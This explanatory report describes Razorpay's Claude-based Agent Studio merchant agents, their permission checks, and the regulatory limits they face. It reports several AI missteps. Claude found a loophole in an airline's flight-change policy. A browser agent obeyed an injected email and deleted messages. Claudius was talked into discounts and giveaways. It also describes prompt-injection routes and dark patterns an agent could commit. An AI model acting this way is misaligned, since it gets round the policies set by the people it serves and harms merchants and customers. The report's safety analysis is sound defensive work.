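# Razorpay's Claude-based payment agents for merchants

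## What Razorpay announced in March 2026

Razorpay is an Indian company that handles online payments for businesses. Harshil Mathur, now its chief executive, and Shashank Kumar founded it in 2014. It has since expanded from accepting payments into banking, payouts, payroll and lending, according to The Next Web's *India’s Razorpay files for IPO through the confidential route*. Business Standard's *Razorpay IPO to include ₹2,700 crore fresh issue, large investor OFS* (2026) reported on 3 December that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. Nearly 80% of its merchants, the businesses that accept payments through it, are small businesses, digital-first brands and start-ups, according to Inc42's *Razorpay’s Biggest Bet*.

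On 12 March 2026, Razorpay announced Agent Studio, a marketplace of AI agents for merchants. An agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps with connected tools, within set permissions. Razorpay built Agent Studio with the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. Anthropic is the American company that also makes the Claude language models, which are separate from the toolkit. The first agents follow up abandoned purchases, recover failed subscription payments, respond to payment disputes and forecast cash.

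### The path of an online payment

Suppose a customer is buying ₹2,000 headphones from a small online shop and reaches the checkout, where they choose how to pay. Many Indian buyers use UPI (Unified Payments Interface), an instant bank-to-bank system run by the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI). Others pay by card, and some prefer cash on delivery, where they pay the courier at the door.

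No money has moved yet, because the bank must first approve the payment, a step called authorisation. With UPI, the customer sees the shop's name and the amount in a payment app and enters a PIN. The customer's bank checks the PIN and the balance, and debits the account within seconds. With a card, the bank that issued it checks the payment, usually after the customer enters a one-time password.

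Many customers compare prices, get distracted or balk at the delivery charge, and close the page before paying. This is called abandonment, and the merchant can lose both the sale and any money spent on the advertisement that brought the customer in. The merchant can try again by sending a payment link, a web address that opens a payment page for a set amount, but the customer must still authorise the payment.

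After the bank approves a payment, Razorpay collects the money and transfers it to the merchant's bank account, less fees and refunds, typically a couple of working days later. This transfer is called the settlement. If the fee were 2%, the ₹2,000 headphones would bring in ₹1,960, ignoring tax. If the shop had also refunded ₹500 to another customer that day, the settlement would be ₹1,460. No order in the shop's books has that value, so somebody has to work out which sales, fees and refunds add up to it, a task accountants call reconciliation.

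The delay also affects the merchant's cash flow. A shop can sell well all week and still lack the money to pay wages, because it paid for its stock before the customers' money arrived. Mathur told Inc42, "You are spending all of your cash flow buying inventory to sell."

If the headphones are faulty, the shop can refund the customer. But a customer who says that the parcel never came, or that a stranger used the card, may dispute the payment with the bank. The bank can then seek a chargeback, which reverses the payment. The merchant has a limited time to contest it with evidence such as an invoice or proof of delivery. A merchant who misses the deadline generally loses the money, even if the parcel did arrive.

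For a subscription, the customer gives the merchant a mandate, a standing permission to collect recurring payments, so later renewals go through without the customer returning to the checkout. A renewal can fail because the account is short of money, the card has expired or the customer has cancelled the mandate. In the first two cases the customer hasn't decided to leave, but the merchant can still lose them because nobody followed up.

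Merchants can lose money or time through abandonment, failed renewals, disputes and cash shortfalls. Firms of all sizes face these problems, but Mathur told Inc42 that large companies can hire teams to deal with them and small ones mostly cannot. He pointed out that a team is a fixed cost, since a merchant might hire 20 people and then get no orders. An agent runs only when a transaction or some other event triggers it. This is a reasonable argument about cost, but whether an agent pays for itself also depends on the price of each run and how often it recovers money the merchant would otherwise have lost.

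### The announcement at FTX 2026

Razorpay presented Agent Studio in Bengaluru at FTX, its annual event, then in its seventh edition. In its press release, Razorpay (2026) named four agents and called them "production-ready":

- The Abandoned Cart Conversion Agent contacts a customer who left during checkout, by voice or message, and asks why. It can offer a small discount before it sends a payment link. Razorpay's partners here are Nugget, a customer-service AI product from the food delivery company Zomato, and SuperU, which makes voice agents.
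- The Subscription Recovery Agent follows up failed subscription payments, also by voice. The partner is ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic speech.
- The Dispute Responder Agent answers payment disputes on the merchant's behalf. Razorpay promised "a higher win-rate" but gave no figure, and did not name the rate it was comparing with.
- The Cashflow Forecaster Agent predicts the merchant's cash position and warns of gaps.

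These agents need information from outside Razorpay, so merchants can link them to other systems. The release mentioned the shop software Shopify, the shipping service Shiprocket, WhatsApp, Slack and the accounting programs Tally and QuickBooks, among others. Mathur gave the example of a dispute in an interview with the news agency ANI, carried in The Tribune's *World's first platform built on top of payments* (2026). An agent can check the payment's status, look up the order on Shopify and get proof of delivery from the logistics company, while a person would have to open three systems.

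Mathur argued at the event that businesses need "intelligence that can act" rather than more software. He called Agent Studio the beginning of "a new operating layer for businesses", with agents working alongside staff. Irina Ghose, managing director of Anthropic India, said Razorpay's work with Claude showed how agents could address real problems in commerce, such as revenue recovery, disputes and cash flow prediction. Both spoke on launch day for companies with an interest in promoting the product, and neither offered results from merchants.

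Razorpay also called Agent Studio a world first, but was inconsistent about what made it one. In one line of the release, the company described it as the first AI-powered platform where agents work alongside businesses, which is hard to believe in 2026. Elsewhere it described the product as the first "Agent Studio", which is Razorpay's own name for it. Mathur made the narrower claim that it was the first agent platform built on top of payments. That could be true, but Razorpay offered no comparison with rival products to support it. Abrar (2026), in *Razorpay unveils AI platform to automate payment operations for businesses*, sensibly attributed the claim to the company.

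Agent Studio is for merchants. Razorpay had already worked with Anthropic on a February 2026 pilot that let consumers pay by UPI inside Claude.

### Why one list has four agents and another has eight

Razorpay's launch blog listed eight pre-built agents instead of four. One of the extra entries is a repeat, because the abandoned cart agent appears twice with the same description, once "Powered by SuperU" and once "Powered by Nugget by Zomato". The press release lists it as one agent with two partners.

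The other three are additional agents. Two deal with what Indian retailers call RTO, or return to origin, when a courier brings a parcel back to the seller undelivered. This is a particular problem with cash on delivery, because the merchant has paid for shipping and the customer has paid nothing. RTO Shield looks for risky cash-on-delivery orders before dispatch, using a language model to check the address, along with data on postcodes with a bad record. RTO Insights searches past returns for patterns by postcode, product and customer. The third agent, Settlement Insights, sends the merchant a daily summary of settlements on WhatsApp.

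It is less clear why the press release left these three out. The release called its four the "initial rollout", so Razorpay may have been keeping the headline list short. The page record shows that Razorpay posted the blog on 12 March and edited it on 21 April (Razorpay, 2026), so it may also have added some of the three later. The eight entries may therefore not be the list that readers saw on launch day.

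Razorpay's product page shows seven agents, which matches the blog's list if the cart agent is counted once. Seven is the best count of the distinct agents. Razorpay's *Sprint 2026* (2026), a separate catalogue of new products, lists only four under Agent Studio, with RTO Shield in place of the cart agent that appears in the press release's four. This is not good evidence that Razorpay had dropped the cart agent, because the catalogue is carelessly put together. It has a description of parcel returns under the cash flow agent and one of chargebacks under RTO Shield.

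The descriptions also differ in substance. Razorpay called the cart agent "voice-led" in the press release, but in the blog it said the agent contacts customers by WhatsApp or email. A merchant reading both would not know whether the agent phones customers.

### The Agentic Experience Platform

On the same day, Razorpay announced a second product, the Agentic Experience Platform, which it built with Claude. The platform replaces the forms, manuals and menus merchants use in Razorpay with requests in ordinary language, while the agents in Agent Studio take on continuing jobs, such as chasing failed renewals. Razorpay described three parts of the platform.

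Agentic Onboarding is for new merchants. They supply a few details, such as a website and a PAN (the permanent account number that India's tax department issues), and the system verifies their identity through government infrastructure. Razorpay said this cuts onboarding from 30–45 minutes to five minutes.

With the Agentic Dashboard, a merchant can upload a bank statement and ask the system to match it with Razorpay's settlements, which is the reconciliation problem from the headphone example. Razorpay said this work used to take finance teams hours and now takes seconds.

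Agentic Integration helps developers connect a website or app to Razorpay from inside coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code or app builders such as Replit. According to the release, this takes under ten minutes. Mathur said in The Tribune that the company had completed an integration live on stage in less than two minutes.

Razorpay published no method for any of these figures, and they probably reflect cases where everything goes smoothly. A stage demonstration starts from a prepared project, but a real merchant also has to test refunds and failed payments before trusting the connection with customers' money. Matching a clean bank statement in seconds is plausible, but people doing reconciliation tend to spend most of their time on the entries that do not match.

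### A plan or a launch

Razorpay gave its ready-made merchant agents a limited launch. The buttons in the launch blog invited merchants to "Get Early Access" and led to a sign-up form. Abrar reported a launch, while some news coverage described the merchant agents as planned.

Razorpay was more precise in a later post, written after questions from merchants, journalists and regulators. It described Agent Studio as "currently available in early access", with a free 30-day trial for early partners. The trial came with a set credit limit, which the company said was enough to run agents on real transactions. This is reasonably consistent with "production-ready", since software can be fit to handle real payments while the company still restricts who gets it. But a merchant who read only the press release would have overestimated how widely available the agents were.

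Other parts of the announcement were still plans in March. The release described, in the present tense, a feature called "Build Your Agent" that let merchants describe a task in plain English and get a working agent at once. One example was an agent that reminds high-risk loan defaulters to keep money in their accounts. But the launch blog described the tool as a beta that "will enable" staff to create agents, and a later Razorpay post gave its launch date as 9 May, at an event in Bangalore. The blog also said the marketplace would open to outside developers later. Mathur told Inc42 that Razorpay also planned to let merchants choose the AI model behind their agents, so that a T-shirt seller, for example, could accept a lower success rate for a lower price.

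The next firm date is 1 July 2026, when version 1.0 of the Agent Studio terms took effect. Razorpay (2026) treats a merchant's sign-up on the Agent Studio website as acceptance of these terms. The listed services include dispute responses, subscription recovery, cash flow forecasting and a workflow builder. They also include Slash, a set of agents that write and review a merchant's software code, which was not in the March announcement. The list does not mention abandoned carts by name, but it is expressly open-ended.

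The published terms and online sign-up suggest that the product was moving out of its trial phase, but they do not prove that early access had ended. Razorpay reserved the right to offer features as "beta", "preview" or "early access", provided as is and without service-level commitments, and did not specify in the terms which agents this covered. As of early December 2026, the terms remain the latest public evidence of the product's status, and there is no known announcement of a general release.

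## How an agent runs inside Agent Studio

An agent in Agent Studio works in runs. After a trigger starts a run, the agent reads data about an order or payment, and a language model chooses a step. Razorpay's software checks the step and carries it out. The agent can repeat this several times before the run ends.

Razorpay has publicly described most of these stages but has said little about the software that connects them. Anthropic's documentation for the Claude Agent SDK partly explains that software by describing what the toolkit can do, but it doesn't cover which features Razorpay uses.

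### From trigger to result

Razorpay lists three triggers for an agent in its July terms: a request from the merchant, a schedule and a named event. A merchant might ask, for example, why yesterday's settlement was smaller than usual. The Settlement Insights agent sends its summary every day, so it probably runs on a schedule. A new dispute or an abandoned checkout would be a named event.

Suppose a shop has turned on the cart agent, and a customer leaves the ₹2,000 headphones at the checkout. The agent needs to know what was in the cart, whether it is still in stock and how to reach the customer. It gets this through connectors, which are authorised links for reading or acting in another system. Razorpay switches some on from the start, including those for its own payment data, WhatsApp, SMS, email, ElevenLabs and Shiprocket. For Shopify or Tally, the merchant must grant access once through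 OAuth, a standard way to let one service into an account on another without sharing the password. All of the merchant's agents can then use the connection. Razorpay says building a new connector typically takes about a week.

Razorpay stresses that its agents read the merchant's own systems and do not search the web for facts. If the shop lists a product at ₹999 on Shopify, the agent reads ₹999. This removes one source of error, because the model does not have to guess the price. Errors remain possible when the shop's record is wrong, for example because nobody updated the stock count.

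The model then chooses what to do. It might first request more information, such as the customer's earlier orders, and then propose a WhatsApp message with a payment link. Before anything is sent, Razorpay checks the proposed action, and if the merchant has set an approval gate, the agent also waits for the merchant's consent. If the action passes and any required consent is given, the software sends the message. The result goes back to the model, which can take another step or finish. Razorpay logs the run.

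The harm a mistake can do depends on the kind of action. Razorpay's terms distinguish between actions that only read data, actions that contact customers, and actions with financial, contractual or regulatory consequences, such as refunds and dispute responses. An unnecessary database query wastes a little time and money. A badly judged message reaches a customer, and a poor dispute response can cost the merchant the payment.

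### What the Claude Agent SDK supplies

A language model on its own only produces text. To send a payment link, it writes a request to use a tool, and ordinary software carries out that request. Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview* describes the SDK as a library that runs this cycle of requests and actions inside the developer's own program, using the same underlying software as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Developers who want more control can call Claude directly and write the cycle themselves, while those who want less work can pay Anthropic to host the whole agent.

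According to Anthropic, the cycle begins when the model receives the task, its standing instructions and descriptions of the tools it can use. The model replies with text, tool requests, or both. The SDK runs any requested tools and returns the results to the model, which replies again. This continues until the model replies without requesting any tools. The SDK then returns a final message with the outcome and the cost.

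For the headphones, the first pass might look up the cart, the second might find the shop's discounts, the third might send the link and the fourth might report that the job was done. Anthropic calls each pass a turn. Developers can limit the number of turns or the amount spent on a run. Without such limits, the model continues until it finishes on its own. A run can exceed its spending limit by the price of one reply, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop, because the SDK counts the cost of each reply only after it arrives.

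The developer also decides which tools the agent can use. Anthropic sets out a fixed order for checking each request:

1. The SDK runs the developer's hooks, which are pieces of the developer's own code that can block a request.
2. It looks for a rule that forbids the tool. Such a rule wins even if a hook has approved the request.
3. It looks for a rule that requires confirmation.
4. It applies the permission mode, a general setting for how much the agent can do without asking.
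5. It looks for a rule that approves the tool in advance.
6. If nothing has settled the matter, it asks a function that the developer has written for leftover cases.

If a developer put a discount check in the function at step 6 but also approved the discount tool in advance, the SDK would approve each request at step 5 and never run the check. The check would run every time if the developer put it in a hook instead.

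The model cannot override these rules. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, the software enforces permissions, while written instructions only influence what the model tries to do. An instruction such as "never offer more than 10%" is therefore weaker than code that rejects a 15% offer. Code is also more reliable in long runs, because when a conversation approaches the limit of what the model can take in at once, the SDK replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit early instructions.

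Besides blocking tool requests, hooks can log every request, change its contents or require a person's approval, according to Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks*. A hook can also set a request aside so that the developer's program can resume it later. This would suit a merchant who answers an approval request on WhatsApp two hours after it arrives, although Razorpay has not said that its approval gates work this way.

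The SDK also supports subagents, which are separate agents that take on part of a task. A dispute agent could send one to find the order while another finds the proof of delivery. Anthropic explains that only a subagent's final message returns to the main agent, so the main agent's conversation doesn't have to include every document. The developer can restrict each subagent to a few tools. This is a sensible design for disputes, but there is no public evidence that Razorpay uses it.

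### What Razorpay had to add

The SDK comes from a programming agent, so its built-in tools read files, edit code, run commands and search the web. It includes nothing specific to Indian payments. Razorpay had to supply tools for payment links, disputes and settlements, as well as connectors to shops and couriers. Razorpay also needed its own software to start runs, because the SDK runs only when a developer's program calls it.

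Razorpay may have built the connectors with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI models to outside tools and data. The SDK supports MCP, and Razorpay lists two MCP products of its own in its 2026 catalogue, but it has not confirmed that Agent Studio's connectors use MCP.

According to Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK*, each session runs as a separate process and keeps its history on the local disk. A restart can erase that history unless the company stores a copy elsewhere. The SDK also reads settings and memory files from the disk by default, so if several customers share a machine, information about one can leak into another's session. A Razorpay agent working for one shop, for example, might mention a competitor's discounts. Anthropic tells developers to turn off that loading and give each customer separate directories.

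Razorpay says that its agents run within its own infrastructure and that each can access only the data of the merchant it serves. It hasn't published how it keeps merchants' data separate. The model may still run outside Razorpay's infrastructure, because in Anthropic's standard set-up the SDK sends each model request to Anthropic or a cloud provider.

An agent that holds the key to a shop's Shopify account could leak the key by mistake or under an attacker's influence. Anthropic recommends keeping such keys outside the agent's environment and having a separate program add them to each outgoing request, so the agent can use the account without having access to the key. Razorpay's description of OAuth explains how a merchant grants access, but not where Razorpay stores the resulting credentials.

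It is also unclear how much of the work Claude does. Razorpay built Agent Studio with Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, but Razorpay's terms allow for models from several providers as well as models it operates itself. Some agents also come from partners such as SuperU, so Claude may not make every decision in every agent. Razorpay promises to record the model behind each run, so a merchant should be able to check afterwards.

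### The checks before each action

Razorpay says that every agent action goes through a separate layer of checks before it takes effect. There are five:

- **Compliance:** the action must stay within regulatory and policy limits.
- **Amount:** payments, discounts and other calculations must match the merchant's settings.
- **Personal data:** the agent must handle it in line with data protection requirements and the consent that the merchant has arranged.
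- **Permitted scope:** the platform blocks any action for which the agent has no permission.
- **Unexpected behaviour:** the platform looks for actions that do not fit the agent's intended function and blocks them.

Razorpay has said only that these checks run at the platform level, independently of the agent. It could run them as SDK hooks, inside its payment systems, or both. Checks on amounts would be safer in the payment systems, because they would still work there if the agent were misconfigured.

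The amount check is the easiest to trust because the software only compares two numbers and doesn't need to understand the conversation. If the shop allows a discount of up to 10% on abandoned carts, the lowest valid price for the ₹2,000 headphones is ₹1,800. If the model proposes 15% off, or ₹1,700, the software rejects the offer. Razorpay also says that agents can only choose from discounts the merchant has already set up.

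But suppose the customer left because delivery would take nine days and they needed the headphones by Friday. The agent misreads this as a complaint about price and offers 10% off. The discount is within the limit, the agent has permission to offer it and the customer has agreed to receive messages. All five checks could pass. The shop would lose the sale anyway or give up ₹200 unnecessarily. A fixed rule can limit the size of this mistake but cannot detect it, because the error is in the model's understanding of the customer.

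Spoken conversations are even harder to check. Software can verify the number on a payment link before sending it, but a voice agent might promise free delivery in the middle of a call. Razorpay screens agents for manipulative language before approving them and monitors their communication patterns afterwards, but it has not described a check on each sentence before the customer hears it.

The check for unexpected behaviour must involve some judgement, because no simple list can cover every action that does not fit an agent's function. It could catch problems that the other four checks miss, but it could also block legitimate actions or let harmful ones through. Razorpay has not published how often either error occurs.

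### How reliably similar agents follow rules

Tests of other agents give some idea of how often a model misapplies a company's policy. In June 2025, Victor Barres and colleagues released τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. One language model plays the customer, and the agent being tested has a written company policy and tools for changing records. The agent passes if it leaves the records in the correct state. In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer also has to change settings on their own phone.

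Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, no model had exceeded 49% on the telecoms tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 96.7% on them, but 81.1% on the retail tasks, which include returns and changes to orders, and 62.6% on the airline tasks. Newer models are more capable, but the gap between these results is a good reason not to assume that success in one business carries over to another.

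When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described a test task in which an airline's policy forbade changes to basic economy flights and the agent was supposed to refuse. Claude found that it could upgrade the ticket first and then change the flights. It failed the task, although the policy permitted each step. A merchant might welcome this workaround or be furious about it, but a check that looks at one action at a time would probably have missed it.

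Prompt injection is a separate danger. An agent reads text written by other people, and an attacker may hide commands for the model in that text. In Agent Studio, the attacker could use a delivery note, a WhatsApp reply or a document in a dispute.

In August 2025, Anthropic measured the danger for a version of Claude that works inside a web browser, using 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new defences and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking. By November 2025, Anthropic had reported a success rate of about 1% in a different test of Opus 4.5 with newer defences.

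None of these tests involved Razorpay's agents, so their scores don't estimate Razorpay's error rate. A browser agent can open almost any website, while an agent in Agent Studio has a narrower job and fewer tools. Razorpay's checks would also stop some attacks, such as a delivery note that tells the agent to give 50% off when the ceiling is 10%. They would not stop a note that persuades the agent to give the full 10%, so a sensible ceiling is a discount the merchant could afford to give every customer.

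### Certification and pricing

Razorpay reviews each agent before publication, including those from merchants and outside developers. It looks at how the agent makes decisions, which data it can see, which actions it can take and how it communicates. It also checks compliance with data protection rules and with India's 2023 guidelines on dark patterns, which are designs that trick or pressure customers. For example, an agent can tell a customer when an offer ends, but it must not invent a deadline.

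Razorpay says the review continues after publication and that it can remove agents that develop problems. This matters because an agent's behaviour can change when its developer switches models or edits its instructions. Razorpay has not published a pass mark, test results or the number of agents it has rejected. Certification therefore shows that an agent has been through Razorpay's review, but merchants cannot use it to compare certified agents.

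Each agent's provider sets the price. A merchant might pay per use, by monthly subscription, or only when the agent achieves a measurable result. Suppose three dispute agents have hypothetical prices of ₹100 per dispute, ₹5,000 a month and ₹250 per win. In a month with 50 disputes and 20 wins, a shop would pay ₹5,000 for any of them. In a month with ten disputes and four wins, it would pay ₹1,000 for either the first or the third, but still ₹5,000 for the subscription.

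Whether paying by outcome is safest for the merchant depends on what counts as an outcome. A customer who abandons a cart at lunch may come back that evening without a reminder. If the agent sends a message in the meantime, its provider could count the sale as a recovery and charge for it. The merchant would need to know how many similar customers return when nobody contacts them.

The provider's costs also vary from run to run. Anthropic puts a small computing container at roughly $0.05 an hour, while a single long agent session can use several dollars' worth of model processing. A short message about headphones should cost far less, but handling a complicated dispute with many documents could be expensive relative to a small payment.

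Calls, SMS messages and emails cost extra, and Razorpay says it shows these charges before the merchant turns on an agent. Under the July terms, Razorpay offers initial access at a promotional rate that can waive fees entirely. It can withdraw the promotion, and it must give at least 30 days' written notice before revising its fees. Merchants who judge an agent during the free period should check whether it would still be worthwhile at full price.

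### Building an agent in plain English

In the plain-English builder, a merchant states the task, chooses the systems the agent can access and sets a few rules. Razorpay's example in its press release is a reminder agent for high-risk loan defaulters.

This is an odd choice for a demonstration of simplicity, because the one-sentence request leaves out most of what a lender would need to decide. Somebody has to define "high-risk" and choose when the agent calls, how often it tries again, and what it does if a relative answers or the borrower says they have lost their job or already paid. A model can fill these gaps with plausible guesses, but a lender should not want it to.

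In an August 2022 circular, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) told lenders that neither they nor their collection agents may call borrowers about overdue loans before 8 a.m. or after 7 p.m. It also prohibited harassment, threats, anonymous or persistent calls, and misleading statements. Collectors must not humiliate borrowers in public or intrude on the privacy of their family and friends. The lender is responsible for the people and companies that collect on its behalf, and using software instead would be unlikely to free it from these duties.

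Razorpay's example concerns defaulters, so a careful lender would follow the collection rules. The limit on hours for calls about overdue loans may not apply to a reminder to someone who has not yet missed a payment.

Software can easily follow some of these rules, such as not dialing at 7.30 p.m. or stopping after a set number of attempts. It is much worse at judging whether a polite sentence has become a threat, or whether the person on the phone is the borrower. Razorpay describes its compliance check only in general terms, as covering "regulatory and policy limits", and has not said whether it includes the RBI's calling hours. A lender would have to ask Razorpay or set the hours itself.

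Razorpay's terms also require a merchant whose agent sends messages to register with the system that India's telecoms regulator requires, use approved templates, hold valid consent and respect opt-outs. Merchants must not base a credit decision on an agent's output unless they have verified the output independently, have the authority to make the decision and have told the person that AI was involved. This restriction could apply if an agent decides which borrowers are high-risk and the lender acts on that, whereas an agent working from the lender's own list of borrowers is only making calls.

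Razorpay's certification may not catch a badly designed loan agent. The company promises to review every agent that a developer publishes in the marketplace, but it has not promised to review agents that merchants build for their own use. The five checks still apply to each action, but the quality of a private agent otherwise depends largely on whoever wrote its instructions, and Razorpay designed the builder for people who do not write software.

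## Recovering abandoned purchases

Many online shops send the same reminder to everyone who leaves a checkout without paying. Razorpay's abandoned cart agent is supposed to do better by asking each customer why they left and choosing a response that fits the reason. This means a language model discusses prices with customers, some of whom will try to bargain with it.

### From a dropped checkout to a paid order

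The agent first has to work out that the customer has abandoned the purchase. Razorpay can see that someone opened a checkout and that no successful payment followed, but the customer may still be looking for a card, or the bank may still be processing a UPI payment. An agent that calls too soon could persuade someone to pay twice. Razorpay hasn't published how long its agent waits. Cashfree, a rival Indian payments company, sells a similar agent that checks the payment's status before it calls, according to the company's *The window most businesses miss for payment follow-ups*.

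Next, the agent reads the cart and the customer's details. It can do little about an unknown shopper who left before entering a phone number or email address.

Razorpay says it verifies that a customer has consented before contacting them. For phone calls it checks the merchant's customer records, and for WhatsApp it applies WhatsApp's rules for businesses. The phone check depends on the accuracy of those records, which are the merchant's responsibility. If a shop wrongly marked every past buyer as having agreed to calls, the check would pass for all of them.

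The agent then calls or writes to the customer. Razorpay's launch materials were inconsistent about whether it uses the phone, but the company's later post again describes a voice call, so calls are probably part of the product. Razorpay has not explained how the agent chooses between calling and writing. A call allows an immediate conversation but interrupts customers, who can answer a message whenever they like.

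Asking why the customer left is the most valuable step, because many reasons have nothing to do with the price. A customer whose one-time password never arrived only needs another chance to pay, and one who was unsure whether the headphones work with their phone needs an answer. A discount would be wasted on either. Yet the sample greeting in Razorpay's press release offers a payment link "with your loyalty discount applied" before the customer has said anything. An agent that opened every call this way would give away ₹200 on a pair of ₹2,000 headphones without learning whether the discount was necessary.

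If an offer would help, the agent picks one of the merchant's approved discounts. It then sends the customer a payment link for the final amount.

The customer must still authorise that payment, even after saying "yes, I'll take them" on the phone. A payment link specifies the payee and the amount, but it doesn't authorise the payment. The customer's bank requires a UPI PIN or, for most card payments, a one-time password, and the agent has neither. The agent shouldn't ask for them either, because requesting a PIN or password over the phone is what fraudsters do. Authorising the payment also lets the customer check the shop's name and the amount one last time. If the agent promised ₹1,800 and the page shows ₹2,000, the customer can close the page without paying.

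### The discount ceiling

Merchants can set the largest discount the agent may offer, and Razorpay's software rejects anything higher. The agent can still decide which approved offer to mention and how to present it.

The ceiling matters because a small discount can take a large share of the profit. Suppose the headphones cost the shop ₹1,400, including delivery and payment fees, and a full-price sale earns ₹600. A 10% discount lowers the price by ₹200, which is a third of the profit. On a ₹2,000 speaker that costs the shop ₹1,900, the same discount would lose ₹100. A merchant with uneven margins therefore needs different limits for different products. The merchant should also test whether a customer can combine two coupons, because Razorpay does not explain in its post how the ceiling applies to them.

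A persistent customer might talk the model out of a written instruction to "protect our margins", but not out of a limit enforced by software.

### When Claude ran a shop

Anthropic has tested what happens when customers bargain with a model that lacks such a limit. In 2025, it worked with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, to put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

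Claudius lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* recounts that employees talked it into issuing many discount codes, which other people then used to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave away a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube, and it sold other metal cubes for less than they cost because it quoted prices without looking them up. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees", Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

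For the second phase, Anthropic used the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It gave Claudius better tools, including a display of what each item had cost, and added a second AI agent as chief executive. The shop's finances improved, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved after the chief executive was added. But the chief executive also tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. Requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting them worked better.

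Anthropic then let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* try to break the system in their newsroom, and they found ways to get free goods. The trade-site article *Will AI Replace Traditional Vending* quotes a Futurism report that the shop offered every item for free and went bankrupt after ordering a PlayStation 5 and live fish.

A hard 10% ceiling on discounts would have blocked the zero prices, the free cube and the 25% codes, however persuasive the customer was. It would not have stopped Claudius from pricing cubes below cost, because it limits only the discount and not the original price. Razorpay handles that problem separately by taking prices from the merchant's shop. The ceiling would also have allowed a 10% discount for every employee, and nearly all of that shop's customers were employees.

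A limit on discounts would not have stopped the refunds and store credits either, so a merchant should check that the cart agent has no permission to issue them. If a merchant wants unusual offers to require approval, a person would be a safer choice than a second copy of the same model.

Claudius's colleagues were trying to trick it for fun, and it ran on models that are old by the standards of December 2026, so its results are weak evidence of how often Razorpay's agent would give in. But setting a ceiling takes the merchant almost no effort, so it is worth doing even if the risk is low.

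An agent can also make odd choices within its spending limit. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a later experiment in which Claude agents traded goods, one agent that was allowed to spend up to $5 on a gift for itself offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls.

### Permission to call and write

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) regulates commercial calls and text messages. People can register a Do Not Disturb preference, but a business can still contact them if it has their explicit consent. TRAI (2025) found that many spam complaints concern businesses the customer had bought from before, which often claim to have that consent. Abandoned-cart calls could easily lead to the same dispute, since the shop thinks it is helping with a purchase that the customer thinks they have already abandoned.

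Time limits make it risky to contact customers about old abandoned carts. In February 2025, TRAI limited consent given for completing an ongoing transaction to seven days. In September 2026, it also gave businesses only seven days to act on a customer's inquiry, according to IANS's *TRAI tightens spam rules, mandates pre-declaration for robocalls* (2026). A shop relying on either rule could call about headphones abandoned on 1 June for only about a week, and would need some other valid consent to call in July.

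TRAI also distinguishes messages by their content, separating service messages, such as delivery updates, from promotional ones. Mondaq's *Telecom Commercial Communications Customer Preference (Second Amendment) Regulations, 2025* explains that TRAI revised the definitions in 2025 after businesses had used service messages to carry promotions. "Your payment failed, here is a new link" could plausibly count as help with an ongoing purchase, while "Come back for 10% off" looks like advertising. The agent might shift from helping to advertising during a call, so a careful merchant would obtain consent for promotions before using it.

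TRAI's September 2026 amendments apply to AI callers because they cover calls that software starts without a person dialling, including calls with an artificial voice. A business must declare these calls and the numbers it uses to its telecom provider in advance, and undeclared calls count as spam, according to Business Standard's *Trai tightens anti-spam rules, brings AI-based detection under framework* (2026). The calls also incur a charge of up to five paise a minute, with exemptions for calls from designated number series. Being treated as a spammer would deter a shop far more than this charge, which comes to at most ten paise for a two-minute call. Razorpay's terms, which took effect in July, require merchants to follow telecom rules in general but do not mention the declaration.

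A shop can also get into trouble over just a few complaints. *Trai Targets Spam Calls From Apps* (Aulakh, 2026) reported that a telecom provider can now act after three customers complain, down from five, if its AI systems have flagged the same sender. The consequences range from new identity checks to disconnection for repeat offenders. A shop that calls 1,000 people would reach three complaints if 0.3% of them complained. TRAI does enforce its rules. *TRAI cracks down on spam calls* (Mehta, 2026) reported totals of about 1.5 million complaints and 374 blacklisted entities.

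WhatsApp requires businesses to get a customer's permission before messaging them and to respect requests to stop. A business can write freely for 24 hours after the customer's last message, but outside that window it must use a template that WhatsApp has approved. So the agent's first message to someone who has just left a checkout usually has to be a template, with details such as the name and product filled in. The model can converse freely only if the customer replies.

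Razorpay says it permanently stops contacting customers who opt out, and that its agents won't come back with a bigger offer after hearing "no". This is a good rule, but it only works if the agent recognises a refusal. A customer who says "I'm driving" is probably busy, while "I'll think about it" is often a polite no. Razorpay hasn't said whether opting out on WhatsApp also stops phone calls, or whether it applies to other shops that use the agent.

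### Pressure and persuasion

India's Central Consumer Protection Authority issued its guidelines on dark patterns in 2023. They cover platforms, advertisers and sellers, according to KPMG's *Dark patterns under scrutiny* (2026), so a merchant can't avoid them by using someone else's software. The guidelines list 13 practices, and a cart agent could commit several of them in one short conversation:

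- **False urgency:** it claims that only two pairs are left when the warehouse has 200.
- **Confirm shaming:** it makes the customer feel guilty for declining.
- **Basket sneaking:** it adds a warranty to the payment link without asking.
- **Drip pricing:** it quotes ₹1,800 and reveals a delivery charge on the payment page.

Razorpay's ban on dark patterns covers discounts that keep growing to push a customer into buying, as well as invented deadlines. Software can check a claimed deadline against the merchant's settings and a stock claim against the inventory. Pressure that contains no false statement, such as asking a hesitant customer the same question four times in a friendly voice, is harder to detect.

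The guidelines define dark patterns in terms of interfaces and user experience on a platform, which fits a web page better than a phone call. But lying about stock on the phone could still be an unfair trade practice, and Razorpay's own ban covers how agents communicate as well as what appears on a screen.

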